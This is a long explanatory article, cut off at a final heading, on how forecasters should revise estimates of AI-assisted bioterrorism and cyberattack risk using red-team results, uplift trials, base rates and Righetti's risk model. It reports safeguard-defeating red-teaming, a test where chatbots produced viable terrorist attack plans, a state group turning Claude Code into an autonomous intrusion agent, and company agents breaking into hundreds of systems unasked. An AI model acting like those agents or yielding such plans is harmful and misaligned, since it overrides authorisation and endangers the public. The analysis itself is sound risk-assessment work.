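# Revising forecasts of AI misuse risk after red-teaming results

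## What a misuse forecast claims and what a red-team test measures

A misuse risk forecast is a stated probability that people using artificial intelligence will cause a defined harm within a defined period, for example that somebody will start an epidemic with an AI system's help next year. Biosecurity researchers publish such forecasts, as do panels of experts and of superforecasters (generalists whose forecasts were unusually accurate in past tournaments). Most of the new evidence comes from AI developers, government institutes and independent laboratories that test models for dangerous abilities. Many of them practise red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful help or to defeat its protections. Testers report scores, success rates and failures, but rarely a probability of harm, so the forecaster has to judge how much a given score should change the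 forecast.

Two results show why that is hard. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts on a written test of troubleshooting in the virology laboratory. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had beginners work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with leading AI models, 5.2% finished the core steps used as a proxy for building a virus, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that chance could easily explain.

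Someone who read only the first result would probably raise their forecast of bioterrorism, and someone who read only the second would probably lower it. Whether either change is justified depends on what the forecast predicts.

### What a forecaster has to fix

The claim "AI makes bioterrorism more likely" is too vague to revise by a sensible amount. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, illustrates how much a usable forecast has to specify. He forecasts the annual probability that a "lone wolf" deliberately starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. An epidemic means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a transmissible pathogen. A lone wolf means one person, or a group of up to five, who is not acting under the direction of a state or a terrorist organisation. These definitions exclude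 some of the best-known cases. The anthrax letters of 2001 did not cause an epidemic in this sense, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had more than five members working on its weapons.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked their panel about a different event from Righetti's: a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A footnote explains that "human-caused" includes accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. The panel's median was 0.3%, twice Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, but because the events differ, the two numbers alone don't show who is more worried. Righetti's estimate excludes a laboratory leak that killed 200,000 people, which the panel's includes. It also covers a lone attacker's virus that killed 20,000 and did modest economic damage, which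 would be too small for the panel's question.

Whether a forecast includes accidents also affects how much it should change in response to evidence. Suppose half of a 0.3% forecast comes from laboratory accidents. If a test result doubled the estimated risk of deliberate attack but didn't change the estimated risk of accidents, the total would rise to 0.45%. Doubling the whole forecast would give 0.6%, which is a third too high.

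The question that Parry and colleagues asked also doesn't require that anyone used AI. A forecaster can estimate AI's share of the risk with conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives a median expert forecast of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The difference is roughly the risk that the experts attribute to AI.

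A forecaster must also decide whether misuse includes harm that no person intended. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a task through its own actions, has begun a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. The article also describes an intermediate case, in which people give an agent a broad research goal and weak oversight, and it takes dangerous steps that they neither requested nor foresaw. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions and put loss of control under malfunctions, so a forecaster who follows them would leave this case out. Including it would also be reasonable, but it is better to decide before such an event, because afterwards people will have a stake in the answer.

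### What testers measure

Red-team testers investigate what the model can do, what people can do with it, and whether safeguards stop them. Readers of the results often confuse these three questions.

A capability evaluation, such as the written virology test, measures the model alone, with its protections removed or set aside. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model that scores near the top of that test, states that the test covers relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability" and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the questions on such tests in technical language, while a beginner may not know which question to ask or may not notice that the answer is wrong.

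Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means no gain. The ratio for the laboratory trial is about 0.8. The ratio is easy to read, but it doesn't show the starting level. An uplift of 5 could mean that the share of beginners who succeed rises from 10% to 50%, or from 0.01% to 0.05%. From the same number of beginners, the second change would add a thousandth as many potential attackers as the first.

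Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Much red-teaming attacks these safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. So when a red team gets a model to answer a forbidden question, it shows that a safeguard failed, but not that the answer would have helped anybody. A study of how much a model helps people can likewise be mistaken for a test of its safeguards. Hong and colleagues gave their beginners models without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous exchanges, so their trial doesn't show how well ordinary commercial products would have blocked an attacker. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download,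 the developer cannot enforce safeguards at all, and a forecaster should give little weight to the ones it shipped with.

Each method also relies on an assumption about the attacker, usually an unstated one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found little agreement on which attackers they were concerned about. Magic, a coding-model company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others say only "low-skilled", and some describe no attacker. This matters to forecasters because even alarming findings from a red-team exercise with trained virologists are only weak evidence about Righetti's lone wolf with a bachelor's degree.

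A misuse forecast also depends on how many people will try, which no capability evaluation, uplift trial or safeguard test measures. Hong and colleagues, for example, paid their 153 participants by the hour, so their trial doesn't show how many people would want to cause an epidemic. Righetti has to estimate attempts separately in his model, and he puts the rate at about 0.03 a year per million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. He doubles that rate in his scenario with strong AI help, a choice he could not have based on any test of a model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the general point that assessing biological risk requires both a sound theory of how AI would raise it and a robust way to test that theory. A test score is incomplete without an account of who would attack and how.

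### Three ways for results to be mixed

People call evidence "mixed" in situations that have little in common.

Sometimes tests measure different things. A model can show extensive knowledge on a written virology test while beginners in a laboratory trial gain little from using it, and both findings can be true. Averaging them would make no sense, but a forecaster can ask why they differ. One popular explanation was tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models do better. At least part of the gap therefore came from the models' limited ability on such tasks, and that part may already be closing.

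In other cases, tests of the same thing disagree. Bengio and colleagues describe such a disagreement in the evidence on uplift. In one study, models without safeguards gave substantial help on harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, mostly without statistical significance. The forecaster then has to look for differences between the studies that might explain the results. Bengio and colleagues name some candidates, including small samples, participants who may not resemble real attackers, and outdated models.

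These two situations can be hard to tell apart. Zhang cites a March 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with ordinary internet search. The novices in that study answered questions about biosecurity, while those in the laboratory trial handled cells and DNA, so the two results only appear to contradict each other about uplift.

A single result can also be ambiguous. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in their trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, so readers can honestly cite the trial for either "no significant help" or "about 40% more success". A developer's statement that it "could not rule out" a dangerous capability, as Anthropic said of its model Claude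 Opus 4, is also ambiguous because it reflects the limits of the testing at least as much as it reflects the model.

### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

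Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that a new model would at least double the number of beginners who can complete a difficult laboratory procedure. Before the model is tested on a hard written exam, the forecaster estimates that it has a 90% chance of passing if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the model passes, the odds of the hypothesis rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

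Had the model failed, the likelihood ratio would have been 10% over 70%, or one seventh, and the belief would have dropped to about 3%. The forecaster expected a pass with probability 42% (0.2 × 0.9 plus 0.8 × 0.3). Weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure, the average belief after the test is 20%, the same as before it. This equality holds in general and is a useful check on honesty, because a forecaster who would raise their estimate after a pass has to be willing to lower it after a failure.

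A result that the forecaster expected either way should therefore change the forecast little or not at all. If the chance of passing is 95% when the hypothesis is true and 90% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and a pass raises the belief from 20% to 21%. If the two chances were equal, the belief would not change. In either case, even an impressive score provides little or no evidence of whether beginners gain. By late 2026, this is roughly the case with the written virology test. Leading models routinely do well on it, so another high score is very little evidence of uplift.

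Developers' statements that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability are also becoming less informative. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that it may soon be difficult or impossible, with existing methods, to clearly rule out that a model has reached the company's next capability threshold. If so, the developer will say "we cannot rule it out" whether or not the model is dangerous.

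Zhang also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. This seems right as a claim about proof but goes too far as a claim about probability, because finding no danger lowers the odds of danger if the testers would probably have found it. If they made only a feeble attempt, they would have found nothing whether or not the system was dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

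To get a misuse forecast from these examples, the forecaster must still convert the belief in uplift into a probability of attack. Suppose the yearly probability of an attack is 0.2% if the model gives beginners no real uplift and 0.6% if it does (both figures are invented). With a 20% belief in uplift, the forecast is 0.8 × 0.2% plus 0.2 × 0.6%, or 0.28%. With a 43% belief, it is about 0.37%, so more than doubling the belief in uplift raises the forecast by only about a third.

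## Base rates from past attacks and recorded misuse

The yearly attack probabilities in that example were invented. In a real forecast, forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened in the past, before they consider new evidence. This works well for card fraud but badly for an epidemic that one person starts on purpose, because there is no clear case of one.

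### Fifty years without an event

An attack of some defined kind that has not happened in the past 50 years could still happen for the first time, so a forecast of zero would be reckless. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the yearly probability could plausibly be. They divide three by the number of years without an attack, which here gives 3/50, or 6%. This approximates a longer calculation. If the yearly probability were p, the chance of 50 years in a row without an attack would be (1 − p)^50. That chance is 61% at p = 1% but only 5% at p = 5.8%, and any higher rate would make the 50-year record surprising.

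That 6% is a ceiling, and it is easy to mistake for an estimate. For a single figure, a forecaster can use a Jeffreys prior (after the statistician Harold Jeffreys). In practice this means adding half an imaginary event and one imaginary year to the record:

yearly probability = (events + 0.5) / (years + 1)

With no events in 50 years, the result is 0.5/51, or about 1%.

Another year without an attack would lower the ceiling only from 6% to 5.9% and the Jeffreys estimate from 0.98% to 0.96%, so a forecaster who noticeably cuts a misuse forecast for that reason is overreacting. A single attack in that year would raise the Jeffreys estimate to 1.5/52, or 2.9%, about three times its current value.

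Much of the 1% comes from the prior rather than the record. Laplace's older convention, which adds one imaginary event and two imaginary years, gives 1.9% from the same data. The record can rule out high rates, but it can hardly distinguish a low rate from a very low one. Fifty years without an event are 95% likely if the true rate is 0.1% a year and 61% likely if it is 1%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Counting alone would require about 330 years without an event to produce Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year. He instead reaches it through a chain of estimated steps, which has its own problems.

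The arithmetic also assumes a constant rate, but whether AI has changed the rate is in dispute. Chatbots that can discuss virology have been widely available only since about 2023. If a forecaster counts only the four years from 2023 to 2026, the Jeffreys estimate for an attack that has not happened is 10% a year and the ceiling is 53%. Four years is too little data for either figure to be credible, so the starting figure has to come from the older record, and the adjustment for AI from other evidence.

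Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think the central weakness of AI risk analysis is that analysts cannot list the possible catastrophes, and so cannot assign probabilities to them. They propose "dark speculation", in which analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios and then estimate the likelihood and damage of each, as an insurer would. This seems worth doing, but people tend to give a risk a higher total probability once somebody has broken it down into vivid scenarios, so it is sensible to write down the base rate before generating them.

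### Which past cases to count

The 1% figure also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes the base rate. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon, making 751 people ill but killing no one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s, apparently without killing anyone, before it turned to the nerve agent sarin. Righetti's count is zero because his definition excludes all of these attacks, but a broader definition would give a higher count.

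The 1977 influenza is the hardest case for a forecaster who includes accidents. The H1N1 strain that spread from China and the Soviet Union that year was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. A virus that had circulated for 25 years would have accumulated many mutations, so most virologists infer that somebody had kept this one in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory, or a trial of a live vaccine may have gone wrong. Few think that anyone released it as a weapon. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. If people did cause it, it would be a human-caused outbreak of the size that Parry and colleagues asked about. The origin of Covid-19 is also disputed.

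| What the forecaster counts, 1977 to 2026 | Cases | Jeffreys estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate epidemic by a lone attacker, over 10,000 deaths | 0 | 1.0% |
| Terrorist attack with a pathogen that made at least ten people ill | 2 | 4.9% |
| Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths, if both the 1977 influenza and Covid-19 were natural | 0 | 1.0% |
| The same, if people caused the 1977 influenza only | 1 | 2.9% |
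| The same, if people caused both | 2 | 4.9% |

The base rate also depends on how far back the forecaster looks. A 50-year window ending in 2026 only just includes the 1977 influenza outbreak, and a forecaster who chose 45 years instead would exclude it without having learned anything about influenza.

A disputed case can count as a fraction of an event. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute applied this rule to questions about laboratory escapes in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A panel would estimate the chance that each outbreak began in a laboratory, and an outbreak with a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the 1977 outbreak had a human origin and a 30% chance that Covid-19 did, the count is 0.8 and the Jeffreys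 estimate is about 2.5% a year. The forecasting panel's 0.3% for 2028 is far lower. Its typical member either doubted that people caused these outbreaks, thought that laboratories had become much safer, or did not start from a count.

The tournament's participants disagreed about deliberate attacks in much the same way. Some wanted to count only confirmed and successful uses of a biological weapon. Others wanted to add attempts, suspected uses, or cases in which a group would have used such a weapon if it could have got one. Most counted only events that met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons. The exception was state use that caused at least 1,000 deaths, where forecasters usually counted Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War.

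The median superforecaster expected non-state groups to carry out one attack killing more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the median biorisk expert expected two. Over 28 years, that is about 3.6% and 7% a year. The experts' figure is higher than the upper bound implied by 50 years without such an attack, so they were predicting that the future would be more dangerous than the past. They may be right, and most teams argued that technology would make pathogens easier to engineer. But the prediction rests on that argument rather than the historical record, and only 14 biorisk experts entered the tournament.

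For natural pandemics, the same forecasters adjusted in the opposite direction, below the base rate. Several teams noted that the historical rate implied a roughly 20% to 24% chance that a pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity by 2100. The median forecasts were 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk experts, and forecasters most often cited better medicine as their reason for going lower. Nobody can check yet whether either adjustment was sound, but readers can see how large each one was because the base rate was stated first.

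A misuse forecast should start with the narrow class, which matches what it predicts, and use the broader classes as a check. A forecaster who starts with a broader class, such as attacks that made ten people ill, must estimate what fraction of them could have killed 10,000, and that fraction may be tiny. Attackers' preferences matter as much as their ability. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically favoured technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. If so, a class of all terrorist groups would contain very few that would choose a virus over a bomb, even with good advice.

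### A forecast from 2005

Forecasts of rare attacks are seldom checked, because the periods are long and the questions vague. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is a partial exception. Richard Lugar, an American senator, sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities in the next 5 years", and for the same probability over ten years. The chemical questions used nearly the same words. The nuclear questions concerned an attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, and the radiological questions concerned a "dirty bomb" that affects a major portion of a city.

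| Attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

None of the attacks in the survey had happened by the time *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reviewed it for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. That conclusion is open to some argument for chemical attacks, because the survey didn't define "major" or "numerous". In 2007 insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine and killed dozens of people, mostly through the blast.

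The decade without attacks makes the experts' forecasts less credible but falls far short of refuting them, even though Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor. An expert who gave a 20% chance of a biological attack within ten years also gave an 80% chance of none. If the four ten-year medians were correct and the risks independent, the chance of no attack of any kind was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6, or about 33%. Lugar noted that the risks are not independent, which probably makes a decade with no attacks somewhat more likely. If the true risks were close to zero, such a decade would have been almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 to 3 against the experts. A reader who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should end up giving the experts' figures about a 25% chance of having been right.

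Booker and colleagues also extended the five-year averages to the 15 years that had passed. They found that the averages implied a 44% to 61% chance of seeing no attacks of any given type, which they compared to flipping a coin. The absence of any one type is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong. The absence of all four is stronger evidence, because the chance of that was about 8% if the types were independent.

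Respondents also overestimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median respondent expected two new nuclear-armed countries within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Twenty years later there has been one, North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006.

The survey's design explains some of this. Lugar chose the participants himself and wrote that it was not a scientific poll. He wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons, and 79% of those who answered thought their own country was spending too little to prevent it. Booker and colleagues found suspiciously many answers between 50% and 59%. For a dirty bomb within ten years, 21% of respondents fell in that range, compared with 6% in the range below and 1% in the range above. Many had probably answered exactly 50%, as people often do when they have no idea, and such answers raise the average. The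 median for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, as if the second five years carried no risk. The charts also put every answer above zero and below 10% into one bar, so readers cannot tell an expert who said 0.1% from one who said 9%, a difference that matters greatly for rare events.

A simple count of past attacks would have produced a slightly better forecast than the experts did. For a forecaster in 2005 who judged that the anthrax letters had killed too few people to qualify, and saw no other case in the previous 50 years, the Jeffreys formula would have given about a 9% chance of an attack in the next ten years. The median expert said 20%, and the average was almost 33%. Experts may have had good reasons to go higher so soon after September 2001, but the survey did not collect their reasoning, so nobody can now check whether they did.

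### Crimes that happen every day

Changes in the rate of cybercrime and fraud are easier to detect than changes in the rate of rare attacks, because there are many more cases. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center alone receives hundreds of thousands of complaints a year. If an agency records 10,000 cases of some fraud annually, chance variation is about 100 either way, so a 5% rise stands out within a year. But if an attack that used to happen once every 50 years started to happen once every 25, the expected number in the next decade would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and most likely nobody would see any difference.

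Even plentiful fraud data do not show how much of the rise in complaints comes from AI. Victims seldom know whether the person who wrote to them used a language model, and complaints also rise when reporting becomes easier. A forecaster can therefore measure the overall rate of fraud fairly well but can barely measure how much of it AI enabled. Data on many small crimes also do not establish the rate of very large ones. Few past cyberattacks have caused more than $1 billion in damage, so a forecast of one again requires the calculations used for rare events.

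### Accounts that Anthropic banned

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, which crime statistics miss. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

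The score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies its factors, so the result is zero if any factor is missing. Guru and colleagues added the factors instead because they wanted to flag a case even when one element was absent, such as working malware with no victim yet. They state that the score therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A rise from 33% to 56% means that the company found a larger share of these accounts worrying, which doesn't justify multiplying an attack forecast by 1.7.

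The accounts' activity is more informative than the score. Anthropic's summary lists 560 accounts that used AI for preparation, such as writing malware, and 54 that used it for "lateral movement", which means moving from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. From the first half of the year to the second, Guru and colleagues found that phishing fell by 8.6% and account discovery, a technique used after a break-in, rose by 8.9%. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. We would expect this pattern if attackers were using AI later in their operations.

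A change in the sample could also produce this rise. An account entered the study only if Anthropic detected it, banned it and had enough detail to map its techniques. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The sample also leaves out attackers who went unnoticed, used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computers. The share can rise even if the number of dangerous users doesn't. In an invented example, the first half contains 400 accounts, of which 134 score medium or higher. If the second half contains the same 134 but only 105 low-risk accounts, because amateurs have moved to other models or analysts no longer write them up in detail, the share rises from about 33% to 56%.

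A forecaster can express this as a likelihood ratio. If such a rise had an 80% chance of appearing when attackers had become more dangerous, and a 40% chance when only detection or selection had changed, the ratio is 2, and a forecaster who started at 50% should move to 67%. The 80% and 40% are guesses, which the company could improve by publishing how many accounts it banned in total and when it changed its detection methods. The revision also applies to hacking, but almost nothing in the data is relevant to biological attacks.

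One case in the study is much stronger evidence than the trend. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group had turned Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into an attack system. According to Guru and colleagues, the group connected the agent to ordinary penetration-testing tools and compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The agent ran commands, exploited weaknesses, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, with human input only at a few key moments, according to IT-Online's reprint of Anthropic's summary. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but received the maximum score of 100. It differed from those accounts because the software around the model linked the stages of an attack together.

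This event was the first to count as an AI-run intrusion by people, so forecasts of such intrusions should have risen sharply. It does not count as a cyberattack that kills people or costs $1 billion, because its purpose was spying and nobody has attributed losses on that scale to it. It still raises the probability that a future attacker with a destructive aim would succeed.

### Quiet records and poor detection

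The absence of known attacks, like a test that finds no danger, is evidence of safety only to the extent that people would have noticed an attack. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody made a serious AI-assisted attempt at a biological weapon last year, and then hears of none. The forecaster's estimate should fall to 2.4% if investigators would have discovered such an attempt 90% of the time, but only to 17% if they would have discovered it 20% of the time.

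The same correction applies to long records. If investigators detect one attempt in five, 50 years without a recorded attempt provide about as much evidence as ten years of perfect observation, and the rule-of-three upper bound rises from 0.06 to 0.3 attempts a year.

The chance of detection also differs by type of event, so a forecaster can't use one figure for all of them. Doctors would almost certainly notice an epidemic with 10,000 deaths. It is less certain that anyone could prove a person had started it, as the dispute over the origin of the 1977 flu epidemic shows. Proof that the person had used AI might depend on the police finding a laptop. Failed attempts are the hardest to detect, but a forecaster needs to know about them to estimate how many people try. So the lack of a known deliberate epidemic is strong evidence that there has not been one, while the lack of known AI-assisted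 attempts is only weak evidence that nobody has made one.

Recent research on the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram suggests how long AI misuse can take to become public. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire in late 2026, draws on interviews with 27 former members, who described using major AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, deploy captured weapons, learn to weaponise drones and study failed attacks. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, so someone who relied on public incidents in 2024 would have counted none of this. The accounts are recollections, and former members may overstate how advanced the group was. The article also mentions that the Houthis in Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket.

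According to the article, no known case has yet reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that safety experts warn about. The article also reports that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got four leading chatbots to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. Because this was a test, it doesn't belong in a count of incidents.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. Though serious, these breaches are malfunctions in Bengio and colleagues' terms and do not belong in the record of AI misuse, because the companies had not told their agents to attack these targets.

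The espionage campaign of 2025 is a useful comparison, because there too an agent carried out most of the operation. It counts as misuse because people chose the victims and wanted the intrusion. The classification should depend on intent, not on the degree of autonomy. Some cases will fall in between. If a criminal sends an agent against one company and it spreads to a hospital, the forecaster should count this as misuse, because a person set out to cause harm of that kind, and should note that the damage went beyond the plan. If a company's employee gives an agent a harmless task and it breaks into a server to complete it, the event is an accident.

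A forecaster can count the accidents separately, and forecast them separately if readers care about total harm from AI. The accidents can also inform the misuse forecast by changing the estimate of what a malicious person could do. An agent that breaks into well-defended systems without being asked could presumably do so when asked, at least if its safeguards failed. This should raise the estimated chance that a cyberattack succeeds, but adding the break-ins to the count of attacks would wrongly treat them as evidence that more people want to carry one out.

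### The first major AI-enabled attack

On 15 October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an event. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he and his coauthors define a major event as a terrorism incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from definitions in laws on advanced AI.

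The threshold is far lower than the 10,000 deaths in Righetti's forecast, so the base rate is higher. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people and seriously injured many others, would have met it if AI had been involved. If only that attack is counted, the Jeffreys estimate for a chemical attack of this size is 2.9% a year, before accounting for any effect of AI. The anthrax letters, with 22 casualties, would not have met the threshold on deaths and injuries.

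In the interview, Casper said that a very large AI-enabled attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. An attack in which a well-protected commercial model gave the decisive help would be evidence against this prediction. But the prediction only covers how the first such attack would happen, so ten years without one would not test it, and a forecaster cannot derive a yearly probability from it. Casper came closer to giving a probability when he said that the trends suggest credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now". He also said that something will eventually happen, but he gave no date, so no outcome could refute that claim.

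"AI-enabled" may be the hardest part of the definition to apply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If that is right, nearly every attacker will soon have used AI for something, and the number of AI-enabled attacks will rise even if AI makes none of them worse. Boko Haram, for example, has many times killed more than 50 people in a single attack. A bombing that its members had improved with a chatbot's advice could meet the casualty threshold, although it would fall outside the cyber, biological and chemical events that the nine predictions cover. To keep such cases from deciding a forecast by accident, the forecaster should count an attack as AI-enabled only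 if there is evidence that it would have failed, or done much less damage, without the AI.

Casper also thought an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by about six months. That would give the ability to people whom no company can ban.

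## Risk models that connect test results to expected harm

A base rate gives a forecaster a starting point, but it has no component that a test of an AI model could change. A risk model replaces that single yearly probability with a chain of estimated quantities, from the number of possible attackers to the resulting deaths or losses, and a test result can change one or more of them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives an example of the kind of conclusion that risk modelers hope to reach: if an AI model scores above a certain level on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), we can be 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. Two risk models from 2025, one of epidemics and one of cyberattacks, are detailed enough for a reader to see how a score is converted into an estimate of harm and how much of that conversion relies on judgement.

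### Six estimates behind 0.15%

Righetti reaches his baseline for an epidemic started by a lone attacker by multiplying five quantities. A sixth turns the probability into deaths.

He first counts the world's possible attackers in three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. He includes only those who could afford the equipment, and he extrapolates the totals from American data on degrees and wealth.

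Technical ability is the share of each group that could make a known virus about as hard to produce as influenza, given a working laboratory and no interference from the police. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about this share. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. Righetti also assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month would carry on for a year. Yet the median answers in a survey of experts implied that 63% of the graduates' successes would come from people who kept going that long. He concludes that an AI system would have to speed up novices substantially within three to six months to make a large difference.

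Operational success is the share of technically able people who would also manage, outside ideal conditions, to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid arrest and release the virus. Lacking direct data, Righetti looked at other difficult crimes. His lower bound is the roughly 6% of plots against American presidents since the Second World War that injured their target, and his upper bound is the 78% success rate in a sample of elaborate heists.

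The attempt rate is how many times a year such people would spend at least a month trying to make a virus as a weapon. Righetti expects this to be the hardest quantity to narrow down. Two roughly comparable cases among science graduates in 30 years would imply about 0.01 attempts a year per million people, while the rate at which Americans plot to kill their president would imply about 0.1. His estimate of 0.03 for graduates is between these figures.

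Spread is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti gives a 40% chance that known designs could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that its release then starts an epidemic. The product is 16%, which he rounds to about 20%. He withholds most of the supporting detail because it is sensitive. He bases his estimate of deaths in an epidemic on natural pandemics, with a central figure of 2.5 million and a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

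| Baseline | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Technical ability | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do it | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Attempts a year per million of them | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attempts a year | 0.00585 | 0.00156 | 0.00026 |

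The last row adds up to 0.0077 attempts a year, or one every 130 years. If 20% of these attempts start an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.153%. PhDs account for about three quarters of that probability, although there are more than 100 times as many graduates as PhDs.

Righetti's summary tables label operational success as the share "caught or stopped", which reverses its meaning, and round the 0.05% up to 0.1%. In the text, he defines it as a success rate, and only that reading gives a total near the 89,000 capable people he reports.

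### Medians, means and rounding

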